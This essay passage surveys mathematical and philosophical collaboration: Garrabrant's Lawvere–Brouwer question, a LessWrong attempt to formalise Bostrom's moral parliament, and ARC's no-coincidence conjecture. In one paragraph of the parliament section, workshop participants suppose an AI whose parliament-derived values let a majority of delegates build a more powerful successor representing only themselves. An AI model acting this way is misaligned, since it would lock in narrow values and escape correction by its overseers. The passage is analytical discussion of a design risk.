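Qiaochu Yuan, who had asked the question before Garrabrant, also pointed out its connection with Lawvere's theorem. The question may be older. A commenter called Marcello found a paper by Jorge Soto-Andrade and Francisco Varela that proves a converse of Lawvere's theorem for ordered sets, with a different notion of continuity. The paper mentions the case of [0,1] as an unsolved problem.

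The failure of the usual argument against X is not enough reason to expect X to exist. In *Cantor's theorem for posets*, Trimble considers a similar question about posets, which are ordered sets in which some pairs may not be comparable. The permitted functions are those that preserve the order. Suppose the table's entries are 0 and 1, with 0 below 1. The only function that moves both entries swaps them, which reverses their order, so every permitted function has a fixed point and Lawvere's theorem doesn't rule out a complete table. Counting doesn't rule one out either, because a poset can have exactly as many members as there are permitted rows. But Trimble proved, with a subtler diagonal argument, that no poset has a complete table.

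His motive was close to Garrabrant's. He wanted to know whether another well-known fixed-point theorem, the one for order-preserving functions, could follow from Lawvere's in this way, and he found that it could not.

### One agent for each policy

Garrabrant originally asked for a homeomorphism between X and [0,1]^X, which would make each policy belong to exactly one agent and similar policies belong to similar agents. Sam Eisenstat proved that no such homeomorphism exists by noticing how much information Lawvere's proof would provide if one did.

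Given a continuous function g from [0,1] to itself, the proof forms the policy h, finds an agent a that has this policy, and uses a's response to itself as the fixed point. If there is a homeomorphism, each of these steps is continuous. The proof would therefore select a fixed point for every g, and that point would change only slightly when g changed slightly.

No such rule exists, as a simple example shows. Let g add a small number t to its input, replacing any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The only fixed point is 1 when t is positive, however small, and 0 when t is negative. As t passes through zero, g changes very little, but its fixed point jumps from one end of the interval to the other.

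Eisenstat's argument needs only a continuous way to choose an agent for each policy. So if a suitable X exists, many agents may share a policy, but any rule for choosing one agent per policy must sometimes jump between agents that are not close. A commenter suggested looking at domain theory, where mathematicians had found a space X homeomorphic to the space of continuous functions from X to itself. Marcello showed that such a space would solve the problem if it could also be continuously collapsed onto a copy of [0,1] inside it. Eisenstat's argument rules this out, because the homeomorphism would provide a continuous choice of agents. Marcello's approach could still work, but only for a space that has a surjection onto its own function space and no such choice.

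### Partial answers from the thread

Most of the thread's progress came from ruling out kinds of space. The user Dacyn, whose name Mennen's summary gives as David Simmons, began with spaces in which distances can be measured, and replaced continuity with uniform continuity. A continuous function can require much more precise inputs in some places than in others. It is uniformly continuous if, for any accuracy you want in the output, one level of precision in the input is enough everywhere. Mennen argued that this matters because an agent's policy must be uniformly continuous if the agent has to compute its response to a given accuracy with a fixed amount of resources, whatever it observes.

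Simmons proved that no space of this kind has a complete table. If the table as a whole is uniformly continuous, then for each whole number k there is a distance such that any two inputs closer than that have entries differing by less than 1/2^k in every row.

1. If all the agents are at least some fixed distance apart, every function is uniformly continuous, and Cantor's theorem applies.
2. Otherwise, for each k in some infinite sequence, choose a pair of agents closer together than the distance for that k.
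3. Construct a uniformly continuous policy whose responses to the two agents in each pair differ by more than 1/2^k. With a careful choice of pairs, this is possible.
4. No row of the table varies that quickly, so the new policy is not in the table.

This is still a diagonal argument in spirit. Cantor's new row differs from every old row in its values, while Simmons's new row requires more precision than any old row can use. The standard diagonal argument fails for [0,1], but others of the same general kind may succeed.

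Simmons then asked whether the table could at least contain every policy up to a fixed level of precision. It can, but Simmons concluded that nobody could feasibly implement such a table. Suppose that an agent's description is an infinite string of binary digits, and consider the policies that give a definite yes or no after reading the first n digits of another agent's description. There are 2^n possible beginnings, so there are 2^(2^n) such policies. Telling them all apart requires reading at least 2^n digits of the acting agent's own description. If agents react to the first 30 digits of each other's descriptions, that is more than a billion digits.

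Mennen supported his preference for ordinary continuity with examples. A constant function whose value is an uncomputable number is uniformly continuous, but no program can compute it, and some functions that a program can compute are not uniformly continuous. After this disagreement, Simmons proved a result about ordinary continuity for all locally compact Polish spaces, a large class that includes the line, the plane and most of the spaces in which computing with points is straightforward. The proofs were by then spread over several comments with many corrections, so Mennen rewrote Simmons's results in a single comment.

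Stuart Armstrong instead tried to build X. In one early comment he used an infinite-dimensional cube, which he took to be compact (roughly, small enough that infinitely many points must crowd together somewhere). Donald Hobson replied with an apparent proof that it was not. After Armstrong answered, Hobson realised that he had used a different topology, the box topology, and conceded that Armstrong's was the standard one.

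In the construction he later withdrew, Armstrong took X to be the number line with the whole numbers removed, which leaves infinitely many separate intervals. He planned to fit the space of policies inside an infinite-dimensional cube, cover it with a space-filling curve (a continuous path that passes through every point of a region), and use the curve to get a map from the intervals to the policies.

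In January 2019, he published a proof that this could not work. The proof rules out every manifold, which is a space that looks like ordinary flat space close up, such as a line or the surface of a sphere. It also rules out any union of countably many manifolds, which includes his intervals. The argument has four steps.

1. Choose a sequence of different agents that gets closer and closer to some limiting agent, and consider only how agents respond to the members of this sequence and its limit.
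2. Every continuous way of responding to these agents extends to a continuous policy on the whole of X. So if X has an agent for every policy, it has an agent for every way of responding to the sequence.
3. X is a union of countably many compact pieces, and the responses of the agents in each piece form a compact set. A compact set of responses is thin, in the sense that every response in it has others arbitrarily close by that are not in it. This is because a response can always change its value again further along the sequence.
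4. By a theorem of René Baire, countably many such thin sets cannot fill the whole space of responses. So some policy belongs to no agent.

Armstrong's full theorem is more general and includes Simmons's result for locally compact Polish spaces. Any suitable X would therefore have to be larger or stranger than the spaces people normally use in geometry or physics. The theorem leaves the question open, but it makes a positive answer less useful, because a space of agents too large or strange to compute with would model programs poorly.

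### Answering the question with programs

In November 2017, Eisenstat had already answered a version of the problem stated directly in terms of programs. His agents are programs that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein developed. The oracle takes a program, an input and a probability p. The program may use random numbers and may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and no if it outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise, the oracle may answer at random.

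The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the program would output 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the program would output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half of the time. Christiano's probabilistic logic avoids the liar paradox in much the same way, and the proof that reflective oracles exist also uses Kakutani's theorem.

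Ordinary programs can't provide the table that Garrabrant wanted. If a program could compute a complete table of all the computable functions on the whole numbers, one could add 1 to each entry on its diagonal and get a computable function that is not in the table. Alan Turing's universal machine avoids this because some programs never halt, so the table has blanks. Eisenstat used the oracle to fill in the blanks. Given any program and input, a repaired version does the following:

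1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Ask the oracle whether the original program outputs 1 with a probability greater than the midpoint of the interval.
3. Toss a fair coin. On heads, output 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no.
4. On tails, keep the upper half of the interval if the answer was yes and the lower half if it was no, then return to step 2.

The repaired program stops with probability 1, since each round has an even chance of ending it. If the original always gave an answer, the repaired program outputs 1 with the same probability as the original. We can number all the programs and make a table whose entry in row i and column n is the probability that repaired program i outputs 1 on input n. Every policy that one of these programs can compute appears as a row, and a program with the oracle can compute the whole table.

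Eisenstat said this answered the question "in spirit". The agents are programs, and computability with the oracle replaces continuity. He said the topological question remained open, but he found the new version just as satisfying for studying agents that reason about each other. He also used his table to derive Brouwer's theorem, but noted that the derivation is circular because Kakutani's theorem generalises Brouwer's.

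Eisenstat's version seems to suit the original purpose better than a topological space would have. Garrabrant wanted continuity so that agents could respond sensibly to each other, and this version achieves that with agents that are recognisably programs, though it still uses an oracle that no real computer can have.

Eisenstat's table also satisfies a stronger condition that Garrabrant had proposed that October. Garrabrant calls a continuous function f from X to [0,1]^X "ubiquitous" if, for every continuous function e from X to [0,1]^X, there is some agent x with f(x) = e(x). Every ubiquitous function is surjective, because e can assign the same policy to every agent. If f is ubiquitous, there is also an agent that cooperates with each opponent with the same probability that the opponent cooperates with it. To show this, let e assign to each agent x the policy "respond to y as y responds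 to x". Any agent x with f(x) = e(x) then responds to each opponent as that opponent responds to x. Similarly, there is an agent that does the reverse, cooperating with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. These two agents can meet without contradiction, because both can cooperate with probability one half.

Eisenstat's programs satisfy the stronger condition because a program can refer to its own source code. Garrabrant suspected that reflective oracles might already have all the benefits he wanted from a topological solution except its simplicity.

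Another positive answer comes from *The Countable Reals* (2024), which constructs a topos (a mathematical universe with its own logic) where the real numbers are countable. Cantor proved that they are uncountable in ordinary mathematics. In this topos there is a surjection from the whole numbers onto the sequences of numbers in [0,1]. Such a sequence is a function from the whole numbers to [0,1], so the whole numbers are a suitable X. Lawvere's theorem then gives a short proof of Brouwer's, as Garrabrant had hoped. Eisenstat had expected that someone could restate his own result in roughly this kind of universe. Neither result provides an ordinary topological space.

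### McCallum's proof

Rupert McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, offers a proof that there is no such topological space. He had earlier announced in Garrabrant's thread that he had found a suitable X and submitted a paper about it to the journal *Geometry & Topology*. The members of X were uncountably long strings of zeros and ones. Mennen pointed out a problem, and McCallum realised that he had used two different topologies on the same set of strings.

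McCallum kept that construction as a variant of the problem. When an agent acts, he counts two agents as close if their strings agree for a long initial stretch, which may be infinite. He uses a different notion when somebody observes the agents, counting them as close if their strings agree in a finite number of chosen places. The first notion is stricter, which makes it easier for the function from agents to policies to be continuous.

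Two topologies alone do not make the problem interesting. If the first topology's notion of closeness were so strict that no two agents counted as close, every function from agents to policies would be continuous, and one would only need enough agents to cover every policy. McCallum therefore adds a condition that makes Lawvere's proof work. Roughly, an agent's response to itself has to vary continuously even under the looser notion of closeness. He argues that his strings meet this condition, so that Brouwer's theorem follows from a generalised form of Lawvere's.

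McCallum concedes that his space of agents may be too big for practical use, and suggests smaller versions. One has an agent for every policy that a program can compute in a reasonable time, but not all of its agents are computable in a reasonable time. When he presented these ideas in a May 2020 forum post, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, Mennen corrected a claim about how long the strings in the smaller versions would be. McCallum accepted that the correction might make these versions less interesting.

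McCallum's proof that no ordinary solution exists relies on Lawvere's argument being constructive, meaning that one can follow it to find a fixed point of a function g, given g and the table. He supposes that a suitable X exists and uses methods from set theory to find a small version of it inside a restricted collection of mathematical objects. This collection contains everything computable from its members but lacks some objects that are harder to obtain. He then looks for a continuous function from [0,1] to itself that belongs to the collection but has no fixed point there. This would be a contradiction, because Lawvere's argument would produce a fixed point inside the collection.

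One reason to doubt the last part is that the known examples of functions with hard-to-find fixed points are in two dimensions. A mailing-list message, *constructive Brouwer fixed point theorem*, mentions a computable function from a square to itself for which every fixed point has an uncomputable coordinate. This can't happen in one dimension. If a computable function from [0,1] to itself has a fraction as a fixed point, that fixed point is computable. If no fraction is a fixed point, one can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval, because the function's value at each midpoint differs from the midpoint, and a sufficiently accurate calculation shows whether it is above or below.

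The same reasoning applies inside McCallum's restricted collection, because the collection contains everything computable from its members. Every continuous function in the collection from [0,1] to itself therefore has a fixed point that is also in the collection. So the proof appears to fail at this step in the case Garrabrant asked about. The conclusion could still be true, and somebody might repair the proof or find another one.

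Nobody seems to have published this objection, or any other assessment of whether the proof is correct. McCallum revised parts of the preprint, including a condition in the two-topology construction that he had wrongly thought essential, but there is no clear sign that a journal accepted the preprint. The second edition of Higuchi's survey, from October 2026, describes the preprint but doesn't reproduce its topological proofs. It is also unclear whether any person or AI system has settled Garrabrant's question since 2020.

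## Can a forum formalise an idea that is still vague?

Garrabrant's readers could correct each other's proofs because he had given them an exact question. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda also contained the problem of what to do when you are unsure what you ought to do, which nobody had made exact. In 2014, some LessWrong users tried to formalise an existing proposal about moral uncertainty together. They borrowed their method from the Polymath project, which Muehlhauser had cited as a precedent three years earlier.

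### Gowers's experiment

On 27 January 2009, Timothy Gowers announced on his blog that he wanted to attack an unsolved problem in public, with anyone who wanted to join. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) quotes an article in which he and the physicist Michael Nielsen named Linux and Wikipedia as inspirations. Large groups had already worked on mathematics that splits into separate jobs, such as searching for big primes on thousands of home computers, but Gowers wondered about problems that do not split up. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes at length from Gowers's essay, which gives two reasons why a large group might still help. Finding the right idea sometimes takes luck, and a large group has more chances to be lucky. People also know different things, so one person may see at once that a proposed lemma is false when another would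 have needed weeks.

Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, starting with a special case about strings of n digits, each of which is 1, 2 or 3. Replacing every x in a template such as 1x3x with 1, then 2, then 3 gives the strings 1131, 1232 and 1333, which form a "line". According to the theorem, for any fixed fraction, however small, once n is large enough, every collection containing at least that fraction of the strings includes a complete line. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem using advanced methods from another field, ergodic theory. Gowers asked for a combinatorial proof of the special case, or an explanation of why the approach he had in mind was unlikely to work.

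Barany's sociological study *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions* (2010) reports that the group had a combinatorial proof within six weeks. The first people to reply included Terence Tao and a high-school teacher from Arizona. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009), more than two dozen people contributed 800 substantive comments, and Gowers thought the argument would extend easily from the special case to the whole theorem. ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) counts 15 further formal projects. One of them proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 246.

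Gowers began with twelve ground rules. Two of them matter most for what happened on LessWrong.

- **Share your thinking early.** If you believe you could settle something by going away for two weeks, explain why you believe it and see whether the group gets there first.
- **Make each comment one small step.** The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* call the ideal comment a "quantum of progress". It contains a new insight, which may be that some approach fails, and it is short enough for others to absorb and build on.

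Mathematicians usually keep a good idea private until they can publish it. Gowers expected a public, dated record to make them share ideas early, because they would worry that someone else would post the idea first. Barany found that participants treated the ban on private work as a guiding principle rather than a strict rule.

### A parliament of moral theories

Suppose you think eating meat is probably fine, but you give some weight to the view that it is seriously wrong. In 2006, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to handle such cases. He developed it with Toby Ord and published a short description in 2009. You imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. In Bostrom's example, you assign 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism. The utilitarian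 delegates give way on most issues in return for getting their way on the few they care about most, so you might donate part of your income to reducing existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

If the delegates knew that the majority always won, those representing a theory with 51% of the seats would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes always wins. He admitted that he had not said who sets the agenda or how to rule out blackmail between delegates.

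*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* (2014) set out this description and the two Polymath rules, and invited LessWrong to produce a formal version. It asked what properties the model should have, exactly how the delegates should negotiate, and whether a good version would be provably better than other methods. Gowers's group had started with a statement to prove, whereas the LessWrong group had to agree on what the model was before it could prove that the model was better than anything else. The polymath blog mentioned "collaborative formulation of conjectures" only as something that future projects might try.

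### Two options and a cycle

One commenter described a parliament with only one decision to make, between A and B. One theory holds that A is vastly worse than B. Another, which you find slightly more probable, holds that A is a little better. The second theory's delegates have a majority and there is nothing else to trade, so the parliament chooses A. The commenter thought this a bad outcome, but also thought it wrong to exclude such cases, since someone might have one important decision to make on their deathbed. The remaining option was to find some way to count how strongly the delegates feel. Others suggested that the delegates could agree on a policy for every possible decision before learning which one they faced, or that adding dummy bills could give them something to trade.

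A commenter gave an argument for agreeing in advance. This was apparently the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, since the commenter had written a paper with Ord and William MacAskill. Suppose you find three theories equally probable, and they rank three options as follows.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. There is nothing to trade within any one choice, so a parliament that meets afresh for each choice picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone who followed it could pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to get A back.

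Another participant tried to write down a complete model, in which 100 members vote on ten yes-or-no bills in a fixed order. Each member gives every bill a score, and everyone knows all the scores. The participant asked for objections before modelling how the members would negotiate. Readers replied that a fixed order makes some trades impossible, and that one score per bill is not enough. For example, a member who opposes eating people but is happy to eat cows will change sides on "we shouldn't eat people" if the parliament has just decided that cows are people. The participant agreed that this might be a key feature and suggested analysing both versions, but nobody did.

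These comments followed the Polymath rules well. They were short, tentative and useful, but they did not produce a model because the group had no way to decide whether an objection required a new definition or was a drawback to accept.

### Bargaining instead of voting

The most productive suggestion was to drop the voting and use the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. You score every outcome for each party and set a fallback, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. For each possible agreement, you multiply together the parties' gains over the fallback. The solution is the agreement with the largest product.

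Choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains is appealing for moral theories because nobody has to say how bad a lie is under one theory compared with a lost hour of happiness under another. If you measured one theory's values in units a tenth of the size, its gains and every product would be ten times larger, so the same agreement would still have the largest product.

The difficulty is choosing the fallback, because moral theories have no equivalent of the strike that follows when a firm and a union fail to agree. One commenter thought the natural fallback was the result of the delegates voting without trading, a lottery in which each theory gets its favourite option with a probability equal to its credence (how probable you think the theory is). The person who had suggested Nash bargaining offered two alternatives, the worst outcome for each theory or the life of an ordinary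 decent person. Neither alternative takes credence into account, so the more credible theories would need extra bargaining power, which you can give them with exponents. If one theory has nine delegates and another has one, you raise the first theory's gain to the ninth power before multiplying the two gains.

The lottery's defender replied that Bostrom's description already specified what happens without trade, and saw no way to justify anything else. The other commenter answered with a numerical example.

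### A wrong number

In the example, you give 90% credence to one theory and 10% to another. An outcome scores x under the more credible theory and y under the less credible one, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The parliament can reach any pair with x² + y² ≤ 1, so the best agreements lie on the quarter circle x² + y² = 1.

With the lottery, the fallback is (0.9, 0.1). Equal bargaining then means maximising (x − 0.9)(y − 0.1), and the commenter posted a solution of about (0.95, 0.28). The commenter's solution for nine-to-one bargaining from (0, 0) was (0.98, 0.16). The commenter concluded from this comparison that the lottery fallback tends to favour the less credible theory.

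The answer for nine-to-one bargaining is wrong. The task is to maximise x⁹y on the circle, which is the same as maximising its square, x¹⁸y². If s = x², then y² = 1 − s and the square is s⁹(1 − s). Its derivative, 9s⁸ − 10s⁹, is zero at s = 0.9. The correct answer is therefore x = √0.9 ≈ 0.949 and y = √0.1 ≈ 0.316.

| Fallback | Bargaining power | Posted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
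| (0.9, 0.1) | Equal | (0.95, 0.28) | (0.957, 0.289) |
| (0, 0) | Nine to one | (0.98, 0.16) | (0.949, 0.316) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | Nine to one | None | (0.987, 0.160) |

The less credible theory gets 0.316 from nine-to-one bargaining and 0.289 from the lottery fallback, so it does better under nine-to-one bargaining, which is the opposite of the posted conclusion. The posted result of (0.98, 0.16) is very close to what nine-to-one bargaining gives from a fallback of (0.9, 0.1), so the commenter probably changed the exponents and forgot to change the fallback.

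The reversal does not depend on the 90–10 split. With these payoffs, if the more credible theory has credence p, the result depends on whether (1 − √p)(1 − √(1 − p)) is positive, and it always is. Other payoffs can give the opposite result, so the example could not have settled the dispute even with the right figures.

No reply in the thread corrects the figures. The lottery's defender posted an update, but on a different point. If you multiply the gains of all the delegates, you count the gain of a theory with nine delegates nine times, so that theory should have the larger exponent after all. Combining this with the lottery fallback counts credence twice, in the fallback and in the exponents, and the less credible theory gets only 0.160.

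### What the thread settled

Some readers suspected that this bargaining was a roundabout way of putting the theories on a common scale and averaging their scores, weighted by credence. A commenter, owencb (apparently Cotton-Barratt), found an example that could test this.

Suppose you will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. Theory I ranks A above B and C above D, and the gap between A and B is twice the gap between C and D. Theory II ranks B above A and D above C, and the gap between D and C is twice the gap between B and A. The theories are mirror images, so any even-handed method must put them on the same scale. If Theory I has credence 2/3 and Theory II has 1/3, then C scores 2/3 × 1 and D scores 1/3 × 2, so averaging ranks C and D equally.

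For bargaining, take the lottery as the fallback.

1. Under the lottery, Theory I expects 1 and Theory II expects 1/2.
2. Suppose the delegates agree on A if the first choice comes up, and on C with probability y if the second does. Theory I now expects 1 + y/2, and Theory II expects 1 − y.
3. The gains are y/2 and 1/2 − y. Their product is largest when y = 1/4.

The parliament therefore chooses D three times out of four, while averaging gives a tie. A commenter who had expected the two methods to agree withdrew the claim. In the later discussion, owencb's side accepted that, by a theorem of John Harsanyi's, each bargaining result matches an average on some scale, but argued that the scale would have to change with the credences.

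This was the thread's clearest result, and it came from a question with every number fixed.

The comment closest to friendly AI came from someone who had worked on the model at two MIRI-affiliated workshops in Boston. If an AI gets its values from such a parliament and is about to build a more powerful successor, a majority of the delegates could vote for a successor that represents only them. Workshop participants had tried various voting systems and found none that reliably prevented this. Someone replied that the delegates could promise in advance never to vote for such a successor, but acknowledged that some might refuse if they thought they could lock their opponents out first.

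The effort ended without a summary, an agreed list of properties or a chosen model. One participant had proposed writing several formal descriptions of the problem, choosing the one that best matched people's intuitions, and then looking for a method that provably satisfied it, but nobody took up the proposal. The same person said that finding the right score to maximise would be "equivalent to solving the problem". In 2019, someone looking for a thorough treatment of moral parliaments could find only Bostrom's post, this thread and a set of slides.

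### What philosophers did with the model

The slides were by Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, she calls Bostrom's version underspecified and replaces the voting with Nash bargaining. She uses credences as exponents and the lottery as the fallback, so her version counts credence twice, as described above. With only two options, no agreement is better than the lottery for both theories, so the fallback applies. Under her model, if you give 10% credence to the view that eating meat is seriously wrong, you should eat it with 90% probability, however wrong it would be.

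Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, keep the exponents but leave the fallback open, because they find no choice uniquely compelling. They prove that with two theories and two options, using the worst outcome for each theory as the fallback gives the same lottery. This is because, if each theory's scale runs from 0 to 1 and the more credible theory's preferred option is chosen with probability λ, the product is λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p), which is largest when λ = p. This only partly solves the thread's opening case. The parliament no longer always chooses A, but it chooses A slightly more than half the time, however terrible A is according to the other theory.

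Bargaining can reflect how strongly each theory favours an option when there are more issues to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and to common-sense morality. The combinations score as follows under the two theories, with the utilitarian score first.

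| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, under the model she should toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory's expected score is 0. If she treats them as one decision, each theory loses on the issue that matters less to it, and both score 9. So the advice depends on how Jenny divides up her choices, and no division is obviously right short of treating her whole life as one decision. The LessWrong suggestion that delegates should agree on everything in advance amounts to doing that, but nobody can calculate the result.

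The standard alternative is to average the theories' scores, weighted by credence. This needs a common scale, and a theory you barely believe can dominate if the stakes are high enough according to it. Bargaining avoids the common scale and is somewhat harder to dominate. But if you are torn between two charities and every dollar does equal good according to each theory, bargaining ranks splitting your money and tossing a weighted coin for all of it equally. People who want to split their donations usually don't think the coin is just as good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that at least one version of averaging was better, but in the journal version (2024) they call the comparison an open question.

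Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, keep the voting and recommend "proportional chances voting". The delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, and each option's chance of winning is its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions. Newberry and Ord also keep Bostrom's trick, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes wins.

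Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and want the pie. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about all animals, and 20 forbid pork. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. They could not calculate this result, because they give no rule for which deals the delegates make, and they say their proposal falls short of a complete formal specification. It also has the problems that LessWrong readers had found. With one decision and two options, the slightly more credible theory still wins outright, and Newberry and Ord present the cycle of A, B and C as a major theoretical defect.

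Neither paper cites the thread. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored bargaining theory for moral uncertainty, and in a footnote they credit Cotton-Barratt with the idea of trying Nash's solution. In the thread, owencb had used that solution "as suggested in another comment thread". Cotton-Barratt may well have thought of it independently, and the footnote is mainly about how the two authors divided the work. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, says that only Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had discussed internal bargaining. He later developed another version with Kaczmarek and Lloyd. Their paper, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, starts from the intuition that donors should divide their money among charities in proportion to their credences. The thread may have influenced this literature through one participant's memory, but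 it doesn't appear in the references.

### What Polymath needs

Gowers gave his group an exact statement that everyone already knew to be true, a first idea for a new proof, and an account of where that idea got stuck. Readers could ask whether a given comment brought the proof closer. On LessWrong, a comment could be correct and still leave the group no closer to a model, because people disagreed about what the model was for.

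The two efforts also differed in leadership and organisation. Gowers and others regularly summarised the discussion, Nielsen set up a wiki, and Tao led the work on a timeline of the main advances. Tao wrote on the polymath blog that August that "engaged leadership" had turned out to be quite important. The official rules call for a wiki of settled results and regular summaries so that newcomers can catch up. The LessWrong thread had a place for comments about the project itself, but nobody collected what it had established. A determined host could have made the Nash version with the lottery fallback the working definition and asked for theorems about it. Greaves later did roughly this on her own. The vagueness of the idea is therefore not the only explanation for the difference, especially as Gowers could also draw on a blog that many professional mathematicians read.

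An exact question is not enough either. The quarter-circle example was as precise as anything in Gowers's project, and a few lines of calculus would have exposed the mistake, but the thread shows no sign that anyone redid the calculation. In a Polymath project, later comments rely on earlier ones, so people have a reason to check the earlier ones. On LessWrong, the wrong figures supported one side of a dispute about which fallback seemed more natural, and the later discussion didn't use them.

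## Do published conjectures and prizes bring in outside experts?

The LessWrong thread on moral parliaments depended on whoever happened to read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley organisation that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has by contrast tried to reach specialists by stating questions in the specialists' own terms and sometimes paying for answers. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an invited visitor's account, ARC was known for being unusually theoretical and abstract even among AI safety groups. Its most direct appeal to another field is the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which it formulated in 2023 and published in February 2025. ARC hoped the conjecture would interest complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires.

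### From a principle about coincidences to a statement about circuits

The idea comes from Timothy Gowers, who also started the Polymath project. He asked why mathematicians are so confident of some statements that nobody has proved. For example, almost everyone believes that each digit makes up a tenth of π's decimal digits in the long run. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of them. Gowers's no-coincidence principle is that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

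The reason does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good rough explanation for this, but as of 2025 the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman proposed a formal version of the principle for one restricted setting, reversible circuits, so that people could at least ask whether it was true. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates that turns one string of bits into another, and it is reversible if every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. The circuits in the conjecture have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

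The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V that reads a reversible circuit C and a string of advice and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

- For every C that has property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no advice string makes V accept.

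Property P is the outrageous coincidence, and the advice is meant to be the reason for it.

### Why a random circuit almost never has the property

Treating a random reversible circuit as a uniformly random permutation of all 3n-bit strings shows how unlikely the coincidence is.

1. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros.
2. Each has a chance of about 1 in 2^n of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
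3. So we expect about 2^(2n) / 2^n = 2^n such cases.
4. The chance of having none at all is about (1 − 1/2^n)^(2^(2n)), which is close to e^(−2^n).

Suppose n is 20. About a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and we expect about a million of them to give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10^455,000. Neyman suggests making a random circuit from n² layers, each with n gates that act on three bits at a time. This recipe can produce fewer than 10^70,000 different circuits. So if luck were the only way to get property P, we would not expect any of them to have it.

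But some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns n zeros at the end of the input into n ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature that a short piece of advice can describe.

The calculation relies on random circuits behaving like random shuffles. Gowers conjectured that no efficient observer could tell a sufficiently deep random reversible circuit from a random shuffle. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes his conjecture as still wide open, because a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP. Showing that property P is rare requires a much weaker result. If the outputs for any two inputs were independent, Chebyshev's inequality would put a random circuit's chance of having the property below about 1 in 2^n, or one in a million when n is 20. A 2025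 result by Gay and colleagues shows that the outputs are nearly independent.

### The versions that failed

ARC first tried the no-coincidence principle on triangle counts in random networks, where having far more triangles than usual is a coincidence. The principle turned out to be true there, but for a fairly uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to the permanent of a matrix. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple and moved on to circuits, which can express a great many mathematical statements.

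The first circuit version was about ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output was always 1. This version had two faults. Some of the most natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits whose output never changes, so the property is not surprising. V could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs, and accept if every output was 1.

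ARC then considered circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. Running a few inputs is no longer enough to check this, because a circuit might output all zeros too rarely for anyone to find a case by chance. But ordinary random circuits were still too predictable. As far as ARC knows, reversible circuits don't have that problem. Neyman wrote that he would revise the statement again if somebody found another trivial way to satisfy it.

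Readers on LessWrong raised two further points about the conjecture's details. One noticed that if every gate is a Toffoli gate, a reversible gate that flips one bit when two others are both 1, an input of all zeros gives an output of all zeros, so no such circuit could have property P and the conjecture would be trivially true. Neyman's recipe avoids this by choosing from all 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. Another reader asked whether the 99% referred to all random circuits or only to those without property P. ARC replied that the two versions are equivalent if almost no random circuit has the property.

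### Why 99% and not 100%

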